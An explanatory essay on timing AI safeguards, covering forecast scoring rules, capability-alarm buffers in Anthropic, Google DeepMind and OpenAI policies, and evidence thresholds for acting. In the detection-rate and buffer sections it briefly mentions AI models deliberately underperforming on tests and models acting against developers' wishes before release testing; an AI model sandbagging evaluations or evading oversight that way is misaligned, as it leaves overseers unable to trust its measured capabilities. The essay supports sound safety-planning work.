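Lower scores are better. At α = 0.05, the score is the 19-to-1 loss divided by 20, so it rewards a forecaster for reporting the date that a planner with that ratio needs.

Suppose three forecasters each report a 5% quantile. The last column averages the score over the example's distribution, assuming that it is correct:

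| Reported date | Crossing in month 5 | Crossing in month 20 | Crossing in month 40 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 1.85 | 1.38 |
| Month 7.6 | 2.47 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 1.24 |
| Month 14 | 8.55 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

The correct answer, month 7.6, scores best on average but not in any of the three cases shown, so one crossing isn't enough to tell who was the better forecaster. If the crossing came in month 20, the forecaster who said month 14 would look best, even though her date had a 22% chance of being too late and she was supposed to report one with a 5% chance.

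### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule does the same job for probabilities and whole distributions. It is "proper" if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 16% chance of a crossing within 12 months. A judge could score the report by its distance from the outcome, counting a crossing as 1 and no crossing as 0, or by the square of that distance, which is called the Brier score. Lower is again better:

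| Reported chance | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.160 |
| 16% | 0.27 | 0.134 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 |

The plain distance rewards the forecaster for reporting no risk at all, even though it looks fair. The squared distance is proper, so her honest answer of 16% gets the best average score. An organisation that scored its forecasters by plain distance would teach them to ignore every danger they considered less likely than not, including most of the early scenarios that matter for safeguards.

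Gneiting proves that any scoring method suited to a quantile also gives a proper rule for whole distributions when the judge reads the quantile off the forecaster's curve and scores it. But a rule based only on the 5% quantile gives the forecaster no reason to take care over the rest of the curve. Averaging the quantile score over every level from 0% to 100% solves this, and doubling that average gives the widely used continuous ranked probability score. The early tail makes up only a small part of the average, so a team with a high cost ratio should also score the 1% and 5% quantiles separately.

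Even a proper scoring rule can't guarantee honest forecasts, because a forecaster who fears a biological attack may care more about what the planners do than about her score. If her real estimate is 16% but she thinks that won't persuade them to start, she might report 50% and accept a worse average score. Planners can weaken this motive by publishing the cost ratio they will apply, so that she knows they have already allowed for the harm of being late.

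### Looking for a hidden shade in a record

If forecasters never explained how they chose their dates, an outsider can look for signs of shading in their past errors. The economists Graham Elliott, Ivana Komunjer and Allan Timmermann published a method for this in 2005. The method assumes that the forecaster used the available information well and finds the loss function that would make the published forecasts the best choice. With a two-slope loss, the share of crossings that come before the published dates should equal early cost / (early cost + late cost), so an outsider can calculate that share from past forecasts and solve for the ratio of the two costs.

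Carlos Capistrán used this approach in 2008 to study the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts, which tended to be too low from the late 1960s until Paul Volcker became chairman in 1979, and too high from then until 1998. Capistrán concluded that the Federal Reserve may have been cautious rather than irrational. The later forecasts made sense if it considered inflation above its target worse than inflation below it, and the earlier ones if it had the opposite preference.

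Forecasters who were merely slow to recognise a trend would have made similar errors, because inflation rose for much of the first period and fell for much of the second. So a loss function that fits the record shows only that caution could explain it.

The same ambiguity would affect forecasts of AI. Suppose a forecaster has published dates for twelve thresholds, AI has since crossed all of them, and nine of the crossings came before the published date. Three quarters of the crossings were early, so the method implies that the forecaster considered being early three times as bad as being late. She might, for example, be afraid of crying wolf. But there are at least two other explanations:

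- **Luck.** If she had reported correct medians, nine or more of twelve independent crossings would still have come early 7% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 43% to 95%, which allows anything from being early mattering slightly less than being late to its mattering 17 times as much.
- **Bias.** She may have meant to report medians but expected waits about 1.6 times too long. With a spread of 0.7, this also makes three quarters of the crossings early.

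In the running example, the biased forecaster believes the median is month 38 and reports it. The cautious one believes the median is month 24 but reports her 75% quantile, which is also month 38. Since they publish the same date, we can't tell them apart by counting early crossings. One date is enough to estimate a loss ratio, but not to test whether that ratio explains the date.

The difference affects how to correct the next forecast. Someone correcting for bias would divide future dates by 1.6, which recovers month 24 in both cases. If the cautious forecaster then became less sure and widened her spread to 0.9, her 75% quantile would move to month 44, and the same correction would give month 27, although her median would still be month 24. If she stopped shading and reported that median, the correction would give month 15.

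Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann's method can test the explanations with additional information. If the forecaster chose her dates well for her own cost ratio, nothing she knew at the time should predict which crossings would come early, so the share that come early should be the same for narrow and wide forecasts. If she instead multiplied every wait by 1.6, about 91% of crossings would come early when the spread was 0.35, but only about 63% when it was 1.4.

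An outsider would need about 35 forecasts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Far fewer than 70 dangerous capability thresholds have resolved forecasts, so asking forecasters for their medians and spreads beforehand is much more practical.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Some AI developers already have to make such forecasts. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories define "risk tiers", which work much like capability thresholds. For each risk with such tiers, they must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached.

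Developers may give the estimate as a time range or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys, combined forecasts and work with other developers. They must justify the estimate and state their assumptions and uncertainties. This is a good start, but a range without a stated probability is much less useful than a distribution. In the example, "12 to 48 months" has about a two-in-three chance of containing the crossing. A regulator who mistook it for a 90% interval would think the chance of a crossing before month 12 was 5%, when it is 16%.

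The phrase "reasonably foresee" doesn't specify a probability either. One company could take it to mean a 10% chance and another a 50% chance, so their dates in the example would be month 10 and month 24.

The estimate also covers only the developer's own models. If a company expects to be six months behind the leader, its estimate could be six months later than the date when any model first has the capability. A regulator preparing for that earlier date would need to combine estimates from several companies, and a company worried about a competitor's model would need a second forecast.

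Signatories must review their safety frameworks at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks have become inadequate. Yearly reviews alone could be too slow for the team in the example, which has seven weeks to decide. The European AI Office, which oversees these models, receives an unredacted copy of each framework within five business days of the framework's confirmation. It could therefore apply its own cost ratio to any distribution a company supplied, even if the public never saw the forecast.

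It is less clear whether anyone at the AI Office would do this. In a July 2025 statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting warned that nobody at the office had the job of following the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the office's work. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives companies a more precise form, with blanks for each risk's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the justification, the assumptions and the sources of uncertainty. In the example, the percentiles would be months 9.8, 24 and 58.9. A planner with a ratio of 9 to 1 could use the 10th percentile directly, but one with a higher ratio would have to guess the shape of the tail. A lognormal curve through these three points puts the 5th percentile at month 7.6 and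 the 1st at month 4.7, while a log-logistic curve puts them at months 7.2 and 3.7. Adding blanks for the 1st and 5th percentiles would remove this guesswork.

The form also has no place for a cost ratio or a planning date. That keeps the forecast free of hidden caution, but the reader can't tell how the company will use it. Two companies could submit identical percentiles and start work on their safeguards more than a year apart.

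### A model report

A short report can include both the forecast and the decision if it keeps them in separate rows. This one uses the running example, with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | A model from any developer significantly helps people with only basic technical training to make a biological weapon, as defined in version 2 of the company's policy |
| Distribution of the crossing date | 1%: month 4.7; 5%: month 7.6; 10%: month 9.8; 25%: month 15.0; 50%: month 24.0; 75%: month 38.5; 90%: month 58.9 |
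| Assumptions | No model has the capability yet. The waiting time is lognormal with a spread of 0.7. The forecasters found no consistent bias in their past medians and made no correction |
| What could change the early tail | Heavier tails with the same quartiles would move the 5% quantile to month 6.8. A 5% chance of a sudden breakthrough in the next six months would move it to month 4.8 |
| Cost ratio | 19 to 1, based on $400 million for a month of lateness and $21 million for a month of earliness. The company's safety committee chose these figures |
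| Planning date | Safeguards working by month 7.6, the 5% quantile. They take 6 months to build, so the company must decide by month 1.6 |

The forecasters are responsible for the first four rows and the safety committee for the cost ratio. If the committee later decides that 9 to 1 is more accurate, the planning date moves to month 9.8 and the forecast doesn't change. The committee can also update the date when new evidence changes the forecast, without reopening the argument about the ratio. A reader who prefers a ratio of k to 1 can ignore the last two rows and find the date by which the chance of a crossing reaches 1/(k + 1).

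## Setting the size of a safety buffer

The team in the example has to decide by month 1.6 because it has only a forecast to rely on. If a test reliably sounded an alarm some months before a model became dangerous, the team could wait for the alarm before it started building safeguards. The safety buffer between the alarm and the danger has to be wide enough for the team to finish the safeguards before models cross it.

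The alarm test checks for an easier ability that models should acquire first. For biological weapons, testers might ask a model to find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure, assuming that a model that can't do this also can't guide a novice through the whole process.

### How wide the gap has to be

Capability has no natural unit, so in its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computing power. With a sixfold buffer, the warning comes when a model has a sixth of the effective compute at which models become dangerous.

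Suppose a model passes the alarm level the day after a test. Nobody notices until the next test, and models keep improving in the meantime. They go on improving while the team builds its safeguards. The test may also understate what the model can do, in which case the alarm sounds later than it should. To cover all of this, the team needs

buffer = m × G^((i + L)/12)

where G is the growth of effective compute in a year, i is the number of months between tests, L is the lead time in months, and m is the factor by which the test understates the model. If m is 1.5, a model performs in the test like one with two thirds of its effective compute.

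For G, Anthropic's current policy gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, making growth ninefold. This figure is illustrative, not measured. With tests every 3 months and a 6-month lead time, ninefold growth gives a buffer of 9^(9/12), or about 5.2.

| Growth in a year | Months between tests | Lead time (months) | Buffer | Buffer if the test misses a factor of 1.5 |
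|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 1 | 6 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 9-fold | 3 | 6 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| 9-fold | 6 | 6 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| 9-fold | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 81-fold | 1 | 6 | 13.0 | 19.5 |
| 81-fold | 3 | 6 | 27.0 | 40.5 |
| 81-fold | 3 | 3 | 9.0 | 13.5 |

The 81-fold rows assume that progress doubles in speed, a case planners have to take seriously now that Anthropic has declared its threshold for doubled progress met. A sixfold buffer lasts 9.8 months at ninefold growth, slightly more than the nine months the team needs. At 81-fold growth it lasts 4.9 months, which is less than the lead time alone, so the team would be late even if it tested its models every day.

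### Matching the buffer to the cost ratio

The table treats the test's error as known, but the team can only estimate it. Suppose the team's best guess is still a factor of 1.5, with a lognormal spread of 0.4, so there is about a two-in-three chance that the true factor is between 1.0 and 2.2. Suppose also that a model is equally likely to pass the alarm level at any time between two tests, instead of always just after one.

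An overrun happens if a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. As long as growth is steady, widening the buffer brings the safeguards forward by the same number of months in every scenario, so the quantile rule for planning dates applies here too. If being late is k times as bad as being early, the chance of an overrun should be 1/(k + 1). At ninefold growth, with tests every 3 months and a lead time of 6, this gives:

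| Late cost / early cost | Chance of an overrun | Buffer | Average time between readiness and crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.9 | 0 months |
| 3 | 25% | 7.9 | 1.6 months |
| 9 | 10% | 10.3 | 3.0 months |
| 19 | 5% | 12.0 | 3.9 months |
| 99 | 1% | 16.1 | 5.5 months |

At 19 to 1, a team with a good alarm has its safeguards in force for about four months before the crossing, compared with 23 months if it plans from the forecast alone. The alarm therefore helps a lot if the crossing is far enough away. If the crossing is only a few months off, models have already passed the alarm level and the first test comes too late.

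A spread of 0.4 is probably too small, because it has to cover uncertainty about both the test and where the danger begins. With a spread of 0.8, the buffer at 19 to 1 would be about 23, and the safeguards would be ready about seven months early on average.

The pace of progress affects the buffer more than the cost ratio does. Raising the ratio from 19 to 99 widens the buffer from 12 to 16, while doubling the pace of progress widens it from 12 to about 54.

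The team may not know which pace to expect. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can ignore the test's error and assume that a model always passes the alarm level just after a test. A buffer of 27 instead of 5.2 then makes the safeguards nine months early if growth stays ninefold, and prevents them from being four and a half months late if it rises to 81-fold. If a month late is 19 times as bad as a month early, the wider buffer is worthwhile when the chance of the faster pace is above about 9.5%. That figure would be 5% if the two periods were equally long, but a buffer measured in compute covers only half as many months when progress is twice as fast.

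### Anthropic's sixfold buffer and what replaced it

The 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, larger than the fourfold interval, so that training could continue during the tests.

If a model had just missed the alarm level at one test and had four times the effective compute at the next, only a factor of 1.5 would have remained before the dangerous level. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows by that factor in 2.2 months. That was enough for Anthropic because it had promised to pause training if a model reached the alarm level before its safeguards were ready. A developer that pauses doesn't need the buffer to cover its lead time, at least for its own models. Now that Anthropic no longer makes that promise unconditionally,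 it would need a much wider buffer for the same protection.

The policy also set out what would follow an alarm. If the test proved too cautious, with a buffer greater than six, Anthropic would write a new test and update the policy before resuming training. If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would stay paused until the stronger security measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the model's weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

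In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict a buffer with confidence using its existing techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk to be minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later. Some tests had also left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The value of m has to cover omissions like these, and Anthropic had not measured it.

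The policy Anthropic adopted that month dropped the number. It instead required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. The May 2025 version specifies that if Anthropic can't make that case, it will act as though the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had to carry out a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements to a finished model. It used calendar time for the improvements because it had no better way to measure them.

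Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Under the formula, moving from three months to six at ninefold growth multiplies the required buffer by 1.73, so the longer interval is worthwhile only if the extra care reduces m by at least that factor, for example from 2.6 to 1.5. Anthropic said that finishing its most recent round of tests three days late had improved their quality, but it published no figure that could be used to judge whether three extra months were worthwhile.

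A rule that ties tests to effective compute rather than the calendar makes them more frequent as progress speeds up, without anyone having to notice that it has. A fourfold increase takes 7.6 months when effective compute grows ninefold a year, and 3.8 months when it grows 81-fold a year.

Version 3.4, from July 2026, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, contains neither a numerical buffer nor the fourfold rule. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed. It also has 30 days to publish such an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research might be sensible, but doesn't set any.

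### Alert levels at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's current framework comes closest to the original idea. It sets alert thresholds to allow for progress before the next full assessment, and the company may test more often or move the thresholds if progress becomes too fast for its buffer. But the framework sets no fixed interval between full assessments, which take place before the first external release of a new frontier model and again for later versions that are materially more capable. The buffer therefore has to cover a gap whose length depends on the release schedule.

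After an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response. Under the first version of the framework (2024), the company would pause deployment or development if the protections weren't ready, or take further steps such as more precise tests. The 2026 version also lets the company wait until a model reaches the critical level to choose specific protections. If it waited until then to choose one that takes six months to build, the alert would not have made that protection ready any sooner.

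OpenAI's framework has "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests, set in advance, that may mean a model has crossed a capability threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by outside experts, can then check the result. An indicative threshold corresponds to the capability threshold itself rather than a point below it, so it provides a buffer only if OpenAI sets the score cautiously. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and starts work on safeguards if a model looks likely to cross a capability threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

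OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement serves as an early warning, though OpenAI doesn't call it a buffer. A model reaches this level if it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. By then, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the security and safety work it will need at the Critical level, where AI fully automates the research. Nobody has published an estimate of how much effective compute separates the two levels.

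| Policy | What sounds the alarm | When the company tests | Stated buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Tests designed to trigger early | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every 3 months | 6-fold |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No convincing case that the model is far enough below the threshold | Fourfold increase, or 6 months of improvements | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The company's overall risk analysis | Risk Report every 3–6 months, plus extra analyses | None |
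| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Alert thresholds | Before a new frontier model's first outside release, and after material improvements | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Indicative thresholds, or signs that a crossing is likely | Before releases and major internal uses, or earlier if forecasts justify it | None |

OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date. The company's rewritten framework will cover training as well as deployment, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

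### When the alarm comes too late or not at all

Barnett and Thiergart argue that no buffer is reliable, because a buffer works only if a warning ability appears before the dangerous one, testers can measure it, and they then have enough time to respond. They warn that the gap between the two abilities may be smaller than expected, so that a model crosses it between two tests. More frequent testing would help with that, but not if the two abilities arrived together or a breakthrough produced the dangerous one in a way that nobody was monitoring.

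A model can also use up the buffer without further training. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate at exploiting software flaws jumped from 5% to 71% as soon as someone wrote better tools, which would have taken it past an alarm set at 50% in one step. With several attempts, the rate rose to 100%.

When the risk is misuse, a thorough test before release can still catch a sudden jump in capability, and the developer can hold the model back. Barnett and Thiergart worry more about a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because it could do so during training or internal use, before that test takes place.

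They show that these failures are possible, but not how common they are. Developers still take the possibility seriously. In 2024 Anthropic was reassured by smooth improvement, but its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned models.

Even a fairly trustworthy alarm allows the team in the example to postpone work on the safeguards only by months. If the team thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger will arrive without warning, no buffer can bring the chance of an overrun below 10%, so it also needs a backstop, a date by which it will finish the safeguards even if no alarm has sounded. Assume that the alarm works in all other cases and that nobody would notice an unannounced crossing. Postponing the backstop by a month then does harm in only a tenth as many scenarios, which reduces the effective cost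 ratio from 19 to 1.9 and puts the backstop at about month 18. With a 30% chance of no warning, the ratio is 5.7 and the backstop is at about month 12, so the team would have to start building in month 6.

### How long a crossing can go unnoticed

Testers can also miss an ability that is already there. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how this delays the alarm. They place all dangers on a single scale and give the tests a detection rate at each level. Testers take the highest level they have detected as their estimate of how dangerous a model is. If the detection rate is a constant k, the chance that they have still not noticed the crossing when the model is a distance d beyond the threshold is

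e^(−k × d)

The estimate also settles about 1/k below the true level, which is half a unit with strong tests (k = 2) and two units with weak ones (k = 0.5).

In the simulations, danger rises by one unit in each time step, from 0 to 10, and the threshold is at 5. Bova and colleagues then let the detection rate drop to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators lacked the money to design harder tests:

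| Testing | Average lag, if anyone notices | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | 0.5 steps | Almost none |
| Weak at every level | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| Strong up to level 6, then very weak | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| Weak up to level 6, then very weak | 1.27 steps | 40% |
| Threshold moved above the point where testing drops off | About 1 step | Over 80% |

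The average lag hardly changes between the first and third rows, and it falls between the second and fourth. It counts only the crossings that somebody notices, so a company could report a short lag while missing two crossings in five. Harder tests above the threshold matter because they give testers another chance to catch a model they missed with the easier ones. But testing only above the threshold also works poorly. When Bova and colleagues reversed the detection rates, the average lag grew by about one step, and the estimate of danger was far too low by the time models reached the threshold.

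A buffer based on the average delay in noticing a crossing would also be too small. With strong tests, the average delay is half a step, but 5% of crossings go unnoticed for more than 1.5 steps. A team with a 19-to-1 loss ratio would need to allow for 1.5 steps if this delay were its only source of uncertainty.

All these rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real tests, but Bova and colleagues explain why they might be low. Competition draws money away from testing, AI models may deliberately underperform, and staff facing a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive. Their model assumes no false positives, so a lower alarm level always looks better in it.

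### The price of a wide buffer

A wide buffer costs money even if the alarm is accurate. At ninefold growth, doubling the buffer brings the safeguards forward by 3.8 months. The example assumes that each month of earliness costs $21 million, so this would cost about $80 million. Real safeguards can also be expensive. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced in August 2026 adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

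A wide buffer also causes more false alarms, because an ability far below the dangerous level is a poorer guide to whether a model will reach that level. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required stricter safeguards for any model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, defined as succeeding at half of a list of test tasks. A year later, Anthropic decided that abilities at that level didn't call for those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more tests and faster preparation.

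Companies can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an alarm that has proved too sensitive, as Google DeepMind's framework allows. But a company under pressure could also raise a threshold that was set correctly. Anthropic's original rule offered some protection against this because training had to stay paused until the company had written the new test and updated the policy, and the update needed the board's approval.

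Safeguards designed far in advance may also target the wrong danger. A team might spend six months on a filter for questions about known viruses, then find that the model's main strength is designing new toxins. Google DeepMind cites this kind of uncertainty as its reason for leaving some choices until a model reaches the critical level, and Anthropic has stopped listing specific controls for future models because it found such lists too rigid.

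Using more than one alarm can ease the conflict between starting early and knowing what to build. Suppose the first four of the six months of work go into measures that would help against almost any misuse, such as better security and a system for screening requests, and the last two into rules for the particular danger. With tests every three months and ninefold annual growth, the general work has to start at an alarm set a factor of 5.2 below the danger threshold, but the specific work can wait for one set a factor of 2.5 below it.

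Anthropic's 2025 policy used a similar checkpoint. When models could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, the company aimed to have met, or nearly met, its stronger security standard, and would begin testing whether models could automate research. Google DeepMind's "tracked capability levels", added in April 2026, call for proportionate protections against significant risks that appear below the critical levels. A false alarm this early wastes less effort, because the team has built only the parts it would probably need anyway.

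## Choosing when evidence should trigger safeguards

A test, an alarm or a forecast rarely settles whether a model has a dangerous capability, so a team has to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough to act on. The simplest case is one decision about one model. Suppose the team in the example has finished its safeguards and is about to release a new model. The team thinks there is a probability p that the model gives real help with making a biological weapon, and it has to decide whether to switch the safeguards on for the coming month.

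If the team switches them on and the model lacks the capability, it loses the early cost. If it leaves them off and the model has the capability, it loses the late cost. Switching them on is better when

p × late cost > (1 − p) × early cost

which rearranges to

p > early cost / (early cost + late cost)

At a loss ratio of 19 to 1, the team should act on any probability above 5%. The planning rule uses the same fraction to find a date, whereas here the date is fixed and the team checks the probability. A trigger this low produces many false alarms. If the team acted on 20 models that each had a 5% chance of being dangerous, it would expect 19 of them to be harmless.

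Weather forecasters know this rule as the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to work by Ångström in 1922. C is the cost of protection, which the user pays whatever the weather, and L is the loss that bad weather causes without protection. Protecting is worthwhile when the probability of bad weather, p, is above C/L. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the model to Aesop's fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, so C is $60, and a wolf takes three sheep worth $200 each, so L is $600. The boy should therefore have cried wolf whenever he thought the chance of a wolf was above 10%, even though up to 90% of his warnings would have been false.

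The two versions of the rule agree if the late cost is a net figure. The team's safeguards cost $21 million a month even when they are needed, so leaving them off in such a month causes $400 million of harm but saves $21 million, for a net cost of $379 million. Using the net figure moves the trigger from 5% to 5.25%. The correction is small here, but it matters more when safeguards cost nearly as much as the harm they prevent.

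### What a test result can rule out

Suppose the team puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 10% before testing it. The test catches 80% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of harmless ones (its specificity). Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and the test would miss 20 of them. It would also pass 810 of the 900 harmless models. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 830 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.4%. This is below the trigger, so the team can leave the safeguards off.

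If the sensitivity is only 50%, the test misses 50 dangerous models, and a model that passes has a 50 in 860 (5.8%) chance of being dangerous. The team should therefore switch on the safeguards even though the model passed.

The better the models, the better the test has to be. This table keeps the specificity at 90% and the trigger at 5%:

| Chance of danger before the test | Sensitivity needed for a pass to clear the model |
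|---|---|
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 30% | 89% |
| 50% | 95% |

A score that was good enough to clear last year's model may not be good enough to clear this year's. A second test helps only if its errors differ from the first test's. Passing two independent tests with 50% sensitivity would lower the chance that the model has the dangerous ability from 10% to 3.3%, but if both tests miss the ability because nobody gave the model good tools, the second pass adds almost no evidence.

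This is the reasoning behind policies that require safeguards when a developer "cannot rule out" a capability. Such a policy puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. If safeguards were required only when the capability was more likely than not, the team wouldn't act even if the model failed the better test, because the chance of danger would then be only 47%. A developer would also have little reason to improve its tests, since a weak test would rarely trigger safeguards.

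Under "cannot rule out", a better test can save the developer money. Without a test, the developer would have to apply safeguards to every model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, and would lose an average of $18.9 million a month to unneeded safeguards. With the 80% test, it would lose an average of $1.9 million a month on harmless models that fail and $8 million on dangerous ones that pass, so the test is worth about $9 million a month. The 50% test is worth nothing for this decision, because the developer would switch on the safeguards whatever the result.

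A policy that requires safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability still needs to specify a probability. Nobody can rule out a capability completely, so the policy, taken literally, would require safeguards for every model. If it gives no probability, the developer decides case by case what counts as ruling out, perhaps with a release date approaching.

### When to stop waiting for more evidence

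Evidence usually arrives gradually, from repeated tests, reports of misuse and new research. After each result, the team can act or wait for the next one. Statisticians call this problem "quickest change detection". *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a stream of noisy measurements whose average shifts after the 500th, by too little to see by eye. A standard method raises the alarm 60 measurements after the shift. Halving its alarm threshold would speed up detection, but it would also cause a false alarm at measurement 112.

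The mathematician Albert Shiryaev gave the problem its best-known form in 1963. The change happens at an unknown time, and the observer chooses when to raise the alarm so as to minimise

chance of a false alarm + c × average delay after the change

where c is the cost of a unit of delay, measured in false alarms. If the chance of a change is the same in every period, the best rule is to raise the alarm as soon as the probability that the change has already happened reaches a fixed level.

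The observer needs to track only the probability that the change has already happened, because it summarizes all the past evidence on that question. Two observers who both put it at 4% face the same odds from then on, even if one has been watching for a month and the other for three years. Each period, the observer raises the probability a little, since the change may have just happened, and then updates it on the new evidence. A run of reassuring results lowers it again.

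The trade-off also gives a level of p below which the observer should always wait. Let λ be the chance per period that the change happens. Waiting a short time adds expected delay at the rate c × p and reduces the chance of a false alarm at the rate λ × (1 − p), because the change may come in the meantime and make the alarm correct. Waiting is therefore better as long as p is below λ / (c + λ). The best trigger is somewhat higher, because the next result may show that no alarm is needed.

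Liang (2026), in *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models*, computed the best triggers for λ = 5%. The first column translates them into the example, taking a period as a month and a month of delay as $400 million:

| One-off cost of a false alarm | c | Always wait below | Best trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 million | 0.5 | 9.1% | 17.4% |
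| $400 million | 1 | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| $200 million | 2 | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| $80 million | 5 | 1.0% | 1.1% |

Liang also proves that a greater loss from delay never moves the best alarm time later, even if the quality of the evidence varies. The exact percentages depend on how informative the evidence is, which nobody has measured for tests of dangerous capabilities.

Shiryaev's version counts a false alarm as a single fixed loss, however early it comes. That fits steps that are hard to reverse, such as cancelling a release or telling the public that a model is dangerous. If the team can switch a filter on and off each month without added loss, waiting has no special value, and the 5% rule is enough.

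Engineers often set the trigger differently, by capping the chance of a false alarm and then minimising the delay. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of the field, an observer can keep that chance below 5% by waiting until the probability of a change reaches 95%. A safety team that borrowed this convention would wait for 95% even if its own expected losses justified acting at 5%. Moving from 5% to 95% takes enough evidence to multiply the odds by 361. If each month of testing doubled the odds, that would take eight and a half months, and a model that was dangerous from the start would have no safeguards during that time.

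### Ability, forecasts and elapsed time

A policy can tie its trigger to an ability testers have observed, to a forecast, or to a date. Observed ability is the most direct evidence, but it comes too late for safeguards that take six months to build. The team has to start building when the chance that AI will cross the threshold before the safeguards are ready reaches 5%. The planning date of month 7.6 follows this rule. The team can then use test results to decide when to switch on the finished safeguards.

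How well ability triggers work also depends on their wording. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects complaints that companies define their capability levels too loosely to work as triggers. For instance, reasonable people could disagree about what OpenAI's 2023 framework meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. The British government has recommended thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

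A forecast can give earlier warning, but its probability is a judgment that others may dispute. A fixed date is the hardest trigger to dispute, but it does not change with new evidence, so it works best as a backstop for a danger that arrives without warning.

Whatever the evidence, the team doesn't have to take every step at the same probability. The earlier cost estimates split the safeguards into a simple filter and further measures, which together still leave $100 million of harm a month from a dangerous model. Suppose the team could prevent that too by withholding the model, at a cost of $60 million a month in lost benefits. Dividing each step's cost by the harm it prevents gives its own trigger:

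| Step | Cost a month | Harm prevented a month, if the model is dangerous | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple filter | $2 million | $300 million | 0.7% |
| Further safeguards | $19 million | $100 million | 19% |
| Withholding the model | $60 million | $100 million | 60% |

The untested model with a 10% chance of danger should therefore get only the filter. With the filter alone, the expected loss is $12 million a month, compared with $21 million with the full set of safeguards and $40 million with none (leaving aside the harm that only withholding the model would prevent). The 5% trigger was right for a team that had to choose between all the safeguards and none, but this team can use the filter alone. If the model failed the 80% test, the chance of danger would rise to 47% and justify the further safeguards. A second, independent failure would raise it to 88%, enough to justify withholding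 the model.

Stages also reduce the harm from false alarms, since the most frequent alarms trigger the least burdensome steps. But each step needs its own lead time. If the further safeguards take six months to build, the team has to start on them before the chance that its current model is dangerous reaches 19%.

### Disaster aid released on forecasts

Aid agencies have more practice with such triggers than AI developers do. They traditionally raised money after a flood or storm. Under "forecast-based financing", they agree in advance on a forecast level, a set of actions and a budget, and release the money when the forecast reaches that level. The German Red Cross's *Closing the gap* reports that in Uganda, the Red Cross and its partners hand out water-purification tablets, soap and shovels when the chance of flooding is at least 50%.

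The agencies accept that they will sometimes act "in vain". If the forecasts are reliable, a 50% trigger means that up to half of the handouts won't be followed by a flood. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre argues that failing to act early would do more harm over time. The German Red Cross' *Together We Stand* describes the same staging as in the example, reserving disruptive steps such as evacuations for high probabilities. It also says that disaster managers who follow the agreed procedure won't be blamed if the disaster doesn't come. An AI company could usefully adopt the same rule, because an employee who delays a release over a 6% risk will probably turn out to have been "wrong".

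By the cost-loss rule, a 50% trigger is right only if the supplies prevent losses worth twice their cost. Soap and shovels probably prevent more than that, particularly as people can keep them for the next flood. The agencies may have set the trigger higher than the rule implies because their budgets are limited or because donors dislike false alarms.
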